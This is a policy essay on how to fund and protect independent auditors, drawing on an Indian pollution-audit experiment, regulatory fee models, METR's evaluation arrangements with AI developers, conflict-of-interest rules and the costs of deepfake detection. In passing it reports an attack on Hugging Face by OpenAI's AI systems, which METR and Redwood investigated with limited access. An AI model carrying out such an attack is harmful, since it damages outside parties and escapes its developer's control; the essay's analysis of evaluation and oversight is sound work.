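*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and re-checking their work in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

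Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. This happened even though auditors could lose their certification for false reports and no auditing firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

All 473 eligible plants in two regions entered the experiment, which covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and put the other 233, selected at random, under a new one with four changes:

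- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

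Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found 59% over it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
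| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many plants as just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them than at their other plants, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

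Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

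The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's gross cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They can't tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time.

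### What might not carry over to AI

Two laboratories that sample emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a fund can re-check their work and pay them for accuracy. The fund could do the same for AI tests with countable answers. But when careful evaluators can reach different conclusions, a disagreement doesn't show whose work was poor.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. Forty-two firms were working in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could use. Frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators and developers, so even a fund that matched them at random would soon repeat the same pairs.

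A Gujarat auditor spent about three days a year at each plant, but an AI evaluator may need weeks just to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have to learn a client's business, but longer assignments also give auditor and client more time to become friendly. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and re-checkers might have begun to collude if it had run longer.

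In Gujarat, honest reports led plants to clean up when the regulator was likely to punish them. If no regulator can delay a launch or fine a developer, an honest report on a model will probably have less effect. If the evaluator can publish its findings, publicity might partly replace the threat of closure that the plants faced.

Random re-checks are the easiest part to copy. One test with existing tasks costs about $420,000 on the earlier estimate, so eight a year would cost about $3.4 million, and repeating one in five would add about $670,000. A foundation or a government could pay for the re-checks without waiting for a levy.

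### Four fees that companies already pay

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its own auditor. Regulators charge companies large compulsory fees, but mostly to pay for the regulators' own work.

| | Who sets the fee | Size | What it pays for | Who picks the private tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit board (PCAOB) | The board, with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | $306 million in total for 2026 | Inspecting auditors | The audited company |
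| US drug regulator (FDA) | Congress sets the terms and the FDA calculates the rates | About $4.7 million for a new-drug application with clinical data in fiscal 2026 | Reviewing companies' evidence | The drug company, for its own trials |
| UK financial regulator (FCA) | The reviewer's contract | The cost of each review | One expert review of one firm | The FCA, or the firm with the FCA's approval |
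| EU fee on large platforms | The European Commission | About €45 million in total for 2023 | The Commission's supervision | The platform, for its yearly audit |

The FCA's "skilled person" reviews come closest to the scheme for AI. The regulator can order an expert review of a firm it is worried about, appoint the reviewer and make the firm pay. But these reviews respond to a particular concern, while AI developers need routine testing. The reviews' results also often stay private. In 2014, the FCA ordered a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, but declined to publish the full report, which a parliamentary committee released in 2018.

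Drug companies have paid fees for the FDA's reviews since 1992. They owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency loses no money by rejecting one. However, Congress renews the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry before each renewal. The current authorisation ends in September 2027. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. An AI fund would face similar pressure to meet deadlines if developers' fees came with a promise to finish testing before a launch date.

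The EU charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income. Companies that make a loss pay nothing, and Meta has complained that this makes others pay too much. In September 2025, an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct this. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by writing the formula into the law.

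### The audit board under attack

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, listed companies are paying $280.3 million of the PCAOB's 2026 fee, and brokers and dealers are paying the other $25.7 million. The law divides the listed companies' share among them according to their stock-market value, so a company that makes a loss still pays.

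The fee has kept the PCAOB running for more than twenty years, and the board has published many unfavorable results. Senators Warren and Whitehouse wrote to it about findings that 46% of the audits it inspected in one year had deficiencies. For a long time, the PCAOB had more durable funding and more freedom to publish than most AI evaluators have now.

But the fee protects the board much better from the companies it inspects than from the government. The SEC must approve the board's budget and fee every year, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). For 2026 it approved a budget 9.4% smaller than the previous one and cut the board chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%, CFO Dive reported. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor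 Liability Bulletin*. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the 2027 budget is lower again, at $350 million.

Even the money that companies have already paid isn't fully separate from government finances. Automatic federal spending cuts apply to the board's budget, so it had to set aside $20.6 million in 2026. The board gets each year's money back the following year, so the practical effect is small, but a law creating an AI fund should explicitly exempt the fund from these cuts.

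The SEC has also replaced all but one of the board's members since President Trump returned to office, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). In 2025, the House voted to abolish the board in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed that provision.

The same article discusses whether the new board has been lenient with the four largest auditing firms. The table shows the share of their inspected audits in which the board found serious deficiencies.

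| Inspection year | Share with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 figure would have been 14% to 17%. It fell to 8%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The firms may have improved, but unlike the year before, the board published no study explaining how. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the law keeps those challenges secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the board removed findings that its inspectors had proposed. The article admits that its suspicion is partly speculation, and the figures fall well short of proving capture.

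Other changes point towards lighter oversight. In June, the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest auditors employ an outside expert to judge their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August, it was planning to close its office for investors' concerns, Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

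The board had faced the same accusation before. Warren and Whitehouse recall that senators asked the SEC to replace the board's members for weakening enforcement and auditors' independence rules, and that the SEC did so in 2021. Whichever side was right each time, PCAOB inspectors have good reason to pay attention to who controls the SEC.

### Two designs from 2026

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would fund the clearinghouse through an opt-in fee. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to act on their own expertise. It therefore recommends that private auditors do the testing under government oversight.

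Kalkar and colleagues would make the fee compulsory. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign and pay them. The administrator would divide its money among five accounts:

- evaluations themselves
- a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents
- shared methods and new evaluators
- public reporting
- administration and oversight

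The Trump administration has considered a third possibility, an AI watchdog modelled on Finra, the private body that American brokers must join and fund. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes the proposed watchdog as an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. Its independence would depend largely on how many board seats the industry held.

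Developers can decline to pay an opt-in fee, just as they can decline to join a voluntary pool, so the clearinghouse would have to offer them something valuable in return. Connecticut is piloting one possible reward, which lets companies that pass an approved evaluation use it as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. The federal government could also refuse to buy models from developers that don't take part.

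A developer that pays a compulsory fee may still withhold information. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to binding arbitration. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't pass by hiding the evidence. This is a good rule, and voluntary schemes could adopt it now. It is harder to charge a foreign developer that offers its model as a free download and has no American business. Evaluators could test the model without permission, but other developers would have to cover the cost.

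Neutral assignment needs several candidates for each job. If four evaluators are qualified to test for biological risks, and each has a 50% chance of being available and free of conflicts of interest, the administrator would have one candidate or none 31% of the time. A lone candidate could set its own price, and the developer could reasonably complain about delays.

Both designs would use some of the money to help new evaluators get started. Kalkar and colleagues would give them open, time-limited grants, decided separately from evaluation contracts. They would also let specialists bid together, with one organisation responsible for the result. These measures should help within a few years, but a law that required every model to have an assigned evaluator as soon as the law took effect would probably lead to rushed work. It would be safer to begin with a few tests that several evaluators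 can already run.

A fund that assigns every evaluation is a tempting target for capture, because a developer that once had to influence six evaluators would need to influence only one committee. To protect against industry influence, Kalkar and colleagues sensibly give committee members fixed terms, make them disclose conflicts and bar companies and evaluators from voting on awards.

Both designs offer weaker protection against the government. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and fees, and cite the SEC's role at the PCAOB as a model. The events of 2026 show how much power that gives the approver. Kalkar and colleagues do suggest that the body overseeing evaluators might be better outside government, like the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees, but a non-profit would still need legal authority to collect a compulsory fee.

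The clearinghouse would be federal from the start, although the Federation of American Scientists itself warns of growing partisan influence on agencies. CAISI's troubles with the White House in 2026 show the danger of such influence.

A legislature could make either body harder to capture by fixing its budget for five years, staggering its members' terms and letting a court review any early dismissal, as far as the constitution allows. It could also require the body to publish how many findings changed between an evaluator's draft and the final report, and the reason for each change, which is a protection the PCAOB's inspectors don't have.

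### What a levy would raise

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Four such quarters would total $68 billion, and a 0.05% fee on that would raise $34 million, enough to fund two evaluators at the worked budget of $16.45 million each.

The same fee on profit would have raised nothing from Anthropic, which made a net loss of $23.3 billion in that quarter. Most of the loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are or how much they cost to test. A levy that copied the EU's ceiling would therefore have collected nothing from one of the companies that most need testing.

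Tech Policy Press's proposal for a pooled fund would charge each company 0.05% of what it invests in equipment and facilities for general-purpose AI. It estimates that each of the top companies would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Companies would pay the fee even before they had many customers, but developers that rent their computing from a cloud provider would pay too little.

Revenue is a better base, though a fixed percentage would make the fund's income unstable. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so the fee would then have raised $2.8 million a year. No evaluator could sensibly grow twelvefold in a year, or keep its staff if revenue fell as quickly. The PCAOB avoids this by setting its budget first and then dividing the cost among those who pay. If an AI fund needed $100 million and the developers it covered had combined revenue of $250 billion,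 each would pay 0.04% of its revenue.

The fund would also have costs beyond the evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues don't say how much should go into each of their five accounts, so the shares below only illustrate how $34 million might be spent.

| Account | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 60% | $20.4 million |
| Protected reserve | 15% | $5.1 million |
| Shared methods and new evaluators | 10% | $3.4 million |
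| Public reporting | 5% | $1.7 million |
| Administration and oversight | 10% | $3.4 million |

The first account would pay for ten evaluations a year at $2 million each, a price that covers an evaluator's full costs. The reserve would pay for two more if they were needed after an accident or a disputed finding, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block these extra evaluations.

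## Ties that money does not explain: access, computing, staff and the right to publish

Even an evaluator funded entirely by a levy and appointed by a neutral committee would need the developer's cooperation. It couldn't test an unreleased model until the developer gave it access, and it couldn't check the developer's internal safeguards unless someone there showed it the logs. METR takes no money from developers, but it depends on them for access to both models and logs. It also uses their free tokens and hires some of their former staff.

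### How METR arranged its first Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed risks from the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The work had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the text they write while working through a problem. It also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
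2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Until it did so, it could leave silently.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval.

The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an advance. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Under some later agreements, it had to submit reports to the company for approval. METR's Lucas Sato said its published evaluation of GPT-5 left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone.

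The weakest part of the new arrangement was that a company could read its private report, dislike it and leave without the public ever learning that it had taken part. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results dropped out, readers would see a report on four companies and take it as a fair picture of the industry. There is no sign that this happened in METR's pilot, but readers can't rule it out.

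The right to leave gives companies influence even if none of them uses it, because the evaluator wants them to stay. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both its decision to offer the silent exit and how readily it challenged redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it did not disclose the removal of some interesting supporting details.

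Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons harms readers more, since a bank choosing between four suppliers would want to know which has the poorest controls. METR stands by its conclusions, and they may well be right, but its report is better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them.

Access also limits what an evaluator's staff can say in public. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff should base any comment about a developer on public information alone. They may say that a company's safety plan lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should not say that a company "has nothing that comes close" to a given capability. If a company exaggerates how well it monitors its agents, a METR researcher who has seen the monitoring can't correct the claim in an interview unless public evidence also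 contradicts it.

Developers would not share secrets with an evaluator that lacked such confidentiality rules. But the rules also reduce scrutiny inside METR. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it, and everyone else hears a codename such as "playful-panda", so few colleagues could notice if someone was too lenient with a company.

### Free tokens and computing credits

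METR uses free tokens from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. It calls them "significant" but doesn't give their value. In the worked budget above, tokens made up 15% of spending, or 36% when tasks were four times longer.

If an evaluator loses its free tokens for a released model, it can buy them instead. If four developers each supplied a quarter of its tokens, replacing one developer's share would cost $600,000 a year in the first case and $2.4 million in the second, which a funder could hold in reserve. But an evaluator can't buy tokens for a model that isn't on sale, so a developer that wanted to punish it would do more harm by refusing early access than by cutting off its credits.

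Evaluators can more easily give up the free tokens they use for their own programming. If 30 technical staff each used $1,000 worth a month, the bill would be $360,000 a year. An evaluator can buy these tokens from any developer, and it has good reason to pay, because a team that builds all its software with one company's free tools will find it hard to switch. Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code raises the same concern on a much larger scale.

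A sensible rule would let an evaluator accept free tokens from a developer only for testing that developer's models. The developer would then cover part of the cost of checking its own product, and the evaluator would get nothing it could use elsewhere. A stricter funder could pay for all the tokens, which would add 17% to a grant covering the rest of the starting budget. A pooled fund could also buy tokens for several evaluators, so that no developer decided which of them could afford to work.

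An evaluator that keeps taking free tokens should publish the list-price value of each developer's contribution every year. List price overstates what the tokens cost the developer to supply, but it better measures the evaluator's dependence because the evaluator would have to pay it if the donations stopped. Transluce already publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their staff, and could add donated computing to the same page.

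Even when an evaluator pays for its tokens, the developer may still be able to see test questions run on its computers. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps one set of tasks private and compares models' scores on it with their scores on its other tasks. A large gap would suggest that a model had already seen the other tasks. SecureBio also reports only overall scores, so that developers can't pick out particular tasks to train for.

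### Staff, spouses and shares

Evaluators' personal ties became a public issue in September 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left the company for METR.

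A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That answers part of the complaint, but people usually discuss a board seat before they take it, so when the talks began also matters. Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by asking staff to report job offers and board invitations, including those made to a partner, as soon as they become serious.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, has no question about job offers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. METR answered "No" to that question for its November assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR evidently told readers about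 the talks even though the checklist did not require this. METR's AEF-1 checklist for the Frontier Risk Report doesn't mention that a researcher who worked on the report had recently left OpenAI. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

AI companies and safety officials gave Curi the usual reply that the field is small, and said that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Although this is a good argument for hiring them, it does little to justify letting them judge their former employers.

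Suppose 10 of an evaluator's 30 technical staff came from four developers in roughly equal numbers. A rule against evaluating a recent employer would exclude two or three people from any one assessment, leaving at least 27 to fill a team of four. An evaluator with six staff would find the rule much harder to follow and might have to borrow someone from another organisation.

Ties to a rival can also bias an evaluator. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. But the standard prohibits only control by the company being evaluated, so control by a competitor would not break that rule.

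If an evaluator excluded everyone with a tie to any developer, all ten former employees in the example would be barred from every assessment. Bak-Coleman describes a less restrictive rule from the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former Google employee could help test Claude but leave the conclusions to others.

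Moves from evaluators to developers are harder to control. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for developers' staff who become auditors and for auditors who join developers. Developers may accept the second kind out of self-interest, since *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect trade secrets that evaluators see. But California, where METR is based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from taking a new job. An evaluator there may have to rely on removing staff from an assessment once they start discussing a job with the developer.

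Staff who own shares in an AI company need a simpler rule. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. An evaluator could ask new staff to sell their shares, but many former Anthropic employees can't sell most of theirs until spring 2027, so they should not work on evaluations of Claude before then.

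### What three sets of conflict rules cover

The Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, SecureBio helped develop the standard, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed too. So the evaluators helped write the rules they now use to declare themselves independent. Bak-Coleman complains that nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI and that around a third are self-citations, although other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades. But evaluators know from experience how a developer can hamper an assessment, and a medical journal's conflict-of-interest policy would not cover access to a model.

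| | METR's policy | AEF-1 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | METR's own rules | A voluntary standard and checklist | A proposal for the whole industry |
| Financial ties | Reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest | No control by the company under evaluation, and disclosure of relevant conflicts | Compulsory disclosure of financial relationships |
| Job moves | Disclose if a reasonable outsider would trust the work materially less | A specific question about current employment only | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
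| Who checks | METR | The evaluator, with answers that readers can inspect | A non-profit "auditor of auditors" |

METR's reasonable-outsider test is the broadest of the three. It can cover a job offer, a spouse's career or an old friendship, even though it doesn't list them. But METR applies the test to itself, and outsiders can't see conflicts METR considered too minor to mention.

A checklist is easier to verify because readers can compare different evaluators' answers to the same question, but it can miss conflicts that its questions don't cover. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who once helped found an AI company, gave his shares to his sister when he left, and is now assessing the company while she offers him a job there. AEF-1's specific questions would not reveal these conflicts, though its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably should. An evaluator could use both methods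 by answering fixed questions about the past four years and then applying METR's test to anything else.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most demanding proposal, partly because it would also standardise the terms on which companies hire auditors, so that they couldn't choose the most lenient one. Its "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That would need government backing, while any evaluator can adopt the other two sets of rules immediately.

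None of the three would stop an evaluator from worrying about whether it will get access next year. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this pressure, and METR's account of its own pilot supports him. Contract terms can help more, because they limit what the developer can do when it dislikes a finding.

### The clauses a funder should require

A foundation that pays an evaluator usually has no contract with the developer, but it can require the evaluator, as a condition of the grant, to refuse any assessment that lacks certain terms. This works best when several funders require the same terms, because otherwise a developer can choose an evaluator whose funder requires less.

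A funder should require six clauses. Much of the wording already exists in AEF-1, SecureBio's principles and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September on embedded evaluators, which more than 200 people eventually signed.

The first is a list, agreed before work starts, of the models, logs, documents and staff that the evaluator can use. Without one, a developer can narrow the access once it sees what the evaluator may find. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the developer give a reason whenever it refuses a request. SecureBio also asks for versions of models without safety filters or safety training, to learn what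 the models could do if someone got past the safeguards. If its access was inadequate, it says so in the public report.

Readers also need to know how much the evaluator had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so evaluators publishing reports today should not suggest that they could have caught a company determined to deceive them.

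The second clause a funder could require is a minimum period of work, with a right to extend it if the evaluator finds something serious. METR and Redwood had six days on site at OpenAI, and the incident was so large that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. One person carried out METR's earlier test of Anthropic's monitoring over three weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and recommends a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would make it harder for a developer to end the arrangement quietly, but staff who spend years in one office may come to think like their hosts, so evaluators should rotate them.

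The evaluator also needs the right to publish without the developer's approval, because a developer with a veto can negotiate over any unwelcome finding. The developer should get a draft and a short period, such as the week METR allowed, to correct factual errors. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

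Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, but the logs were missing and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could not report the outage. It could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing mistaken gossip about OpenAI, but it also gives the company control over some of the best evidence. A funder should accept it only if the evaluator keeps the right to report a refusal.

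Publication does more good if the company has to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends that developers make a senior employee accountable for reviewing the findings and publish which recommendations they will follow.

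The right to redact needs the most careful drafting, because a broad one can work like a veto on publication. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would permit redaction only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. The evaluator should label every redaction with one of those reasons and explain whether it affects the conclusions. SecureBio already explains how redactions affect its conclusions, and it does not let developers hide poor results. Its staff also withhold details that could help someone make a biological weapon.

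Even proper redactions can leave readers with little evidence to judge, as when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment. In such cases, the full version should go to the developer's board and, where the law allows, to a regulator. The letter also asks developers to let evaluators speak to the board promptly and without filtering. An evaluator could publish some of the redacted material later, for example after the company has fixed a security flaw.

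Payment must not depend on the result, a rule shared by the Forum's letter, SecureBio and Apollo Research. This rule should cover tokens and computing credits as well as cash, since a developer that can cut off credits halfway through a test has much the same power as one that can withhold payment. Apollo charges developers a market price but refuses other grants and investments from companies it evaluates, so a company can't reward a favourable report with a donation. The funder should also promise to keep paying the evaluator's staff if a developer ends the work after a bad finding. It could cover legal costs too, because the letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, much like the safe harbour proposed for uninvited researchers.

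Finally, no company should be able to withdraw without explanation. Developers may object that they can't judge an untested process in advance, and METR's pilot might have attracted fewer than four companies if they hadn't been allowed to leave silently. A reasonable compromise would let a company leave quietly until it receives the first draft findings. After that, the evaluator would publish the name of any company that left, the date and any reason it gave. The company could still keep its secrets, but it could not hide its participation after seeing unfavorable findings.

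## Paying for synthetic-media detection

Organisations that check recordings for signs of AI mostly don't need contracts with AI developers, because they can examine a video without a developer's permission. Their harder problem is paying for a service that must be available whenever a suspicious recording turns up. An evaluator's report on a model may stay useful for months, but a newsroom needs a new check for each recording.

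### Why detection is expensive to keep going

TrueMedia, a non-profit, ran a free detector during the 2024 elections. Kim, who led its machine-learning team, describes the daily work in *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*. TrueMedia's software had to download each recording from TikTok, X, Facebook or wherever it had appeared before a detector could analyse it. Each site stores media differently, and many try to block automated downloads. A ten-second video contains about 250 frames, so TrueMedia checked only a sample. One of its commercial partners checked every frame and took much longer.

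Detectors also lose accuracy as generators change. TrueMedia's engineers couldn't find enough varied deepfakes to train on, so they made their own with many generators. A detector's owner has to repeat that work as new generators come out. *TRIED*, a 2026 paper by anlen and Wojciak from the human rights organisation WITNESS, says that limited money can restrict how often a detector is updated, and that one that isn't updated may miss newer fakes.

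Detection errors often harm people who are not the vendor's customers. Online detectors, for example, wrongly flagged a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. A vendor loses little when its software discredits a stranger, so it has less reason to spend money on preventing such errors.

Organizations that can pay for detection have different needs from those that can't. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes how criminals used a fake video call to steal $25.6 million from a multinational company in Hong Kong. A company facing losses like that can justify an expensive subscription. A local radio station, a county court or an election office may need help twice a year, but urgently, and often with a poor copy of a much-forwarded recording.

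### Why human analysts remain a cost

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 recordings, 50 of them fake, with a detector that is right 90% of the time on both fake and genuine ones.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **140** | **860** | **1,000** |

The detector catches 45 fakes and raises 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms are wrong. Paying an analyst $60 an hour to spend an hour on each of the 140 flagged recordings would cost $8,400. Even with 99% accuracy, about one alarm in six would be false.

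Vendors can make a detector look better by testing it on a collection with more fakes. Kim reports that on videos from TrueMedia's users, about 92% of the alarms were correct, the models caught around 75% of the fakes, and overall accuracy exceeded 90%. Those figures are consistent only if fewer than about a third of the videos were fake. If 30% were fake, about four in ten alarms from the same models would be wrong when used where only 5% of videos are fake.

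Making TrueMedia's models less sensitive would have reduced false alarms but caused them to miss more fakes. TrueMedia combined the votes of several models, which eased this trade-off but didn't remove it. Analysts can also use evidence that the software doesn't analyze, such as other footage of the same event.

### TrueMedia's year

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, launched TrueMedia in January 2024 with money from Camp.org, the foundation of Uber co-founder Garrett Camp. SiliconANGLE's *TrueMedia.org aims to use AI to fight political deepfakes* (2024) reported that TrueMedia expected a "tsunami of disinformation" in the American election. TrueMedia opened its detector to journalists in April and to everyone in September.

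It had about 15 people, including volunteers and interns, according to GeekWire, a Seattle news site. Tax data compiled by Siviq show that it took in $3.1 million in 2024, including $3.0 million in donations and $94,000 from detection work. The detection income would have covered about two weeks of that year's spending.

| Spending in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes | $1,150,000 | 43% |
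| Outside services | $675,000 | 25% |
| Rent | $193,000 | 7% |
| Payments listed as "Partners" | $188,000 | 7% |
| Information technology | $185,000 | 7% |
| Advertising | $118,000 | 4% |
| Travel, office costs, insurance and legal fees | $167,000 | 6% |
| **Total** | **$2,676,000** | |

TrueMedia analysed more than 60,000 items that year, at an average cost of about $45 each. A second year might have cost less because the software already existed. But the engineer who built the whole backend was unpaid, and a permanent service can't rely on unpaid work.

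The donor had no obvious stake in TrueMedia's verdicts, but the organization's internal safeguards were weak. On its tax return, it reported having no conflict-of-interest policy and no notes from its board meeting. An organization that judges whether political recordings are authentic ought to have both, even if it expects to exist for only a year.

TrueMedia closed its service after 13 January 2025. Etzioni told GeekWire that high maintenance costs had contributed to the decision, and that he had always seen TrueMedia as a 2024 project. The group considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but thought that becoming for-profit conflicted with its charter. It ended 2024 with net assets of about $443,000, enough for two months at that year's rate of spending.

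Etzioni also admitted that the tsunami hadn't come, though he thought society was still unprepared for a large attack. A quiet year makes a detection service look unnecessary to whoever funds it, but if the service closes, rebuilding its team for the next bad year will be slow.

Two weeks after closing, TrueMedia released its models, web application and social media bot for anyone to use, including commercially (*Open source release*, 2025). Releasing code costs little and lets others build on it, but doesn't replace the service. According to the web application's page, *deepfake-app*, nobody actively maintains the code. The company that had hosted TrueMedia's models also stopped offering that service after Nvidia bought the company.

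GeekWire reported that Georgetown University took over the project in 2025 and planned to bring it back online that year. A former TrueMedia product manager joined the new team. Georgetown's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School* describes the team as part of the university's public-interest research. The project is active, but in November 2026 the public could still only fill out a form to request access to a test version.

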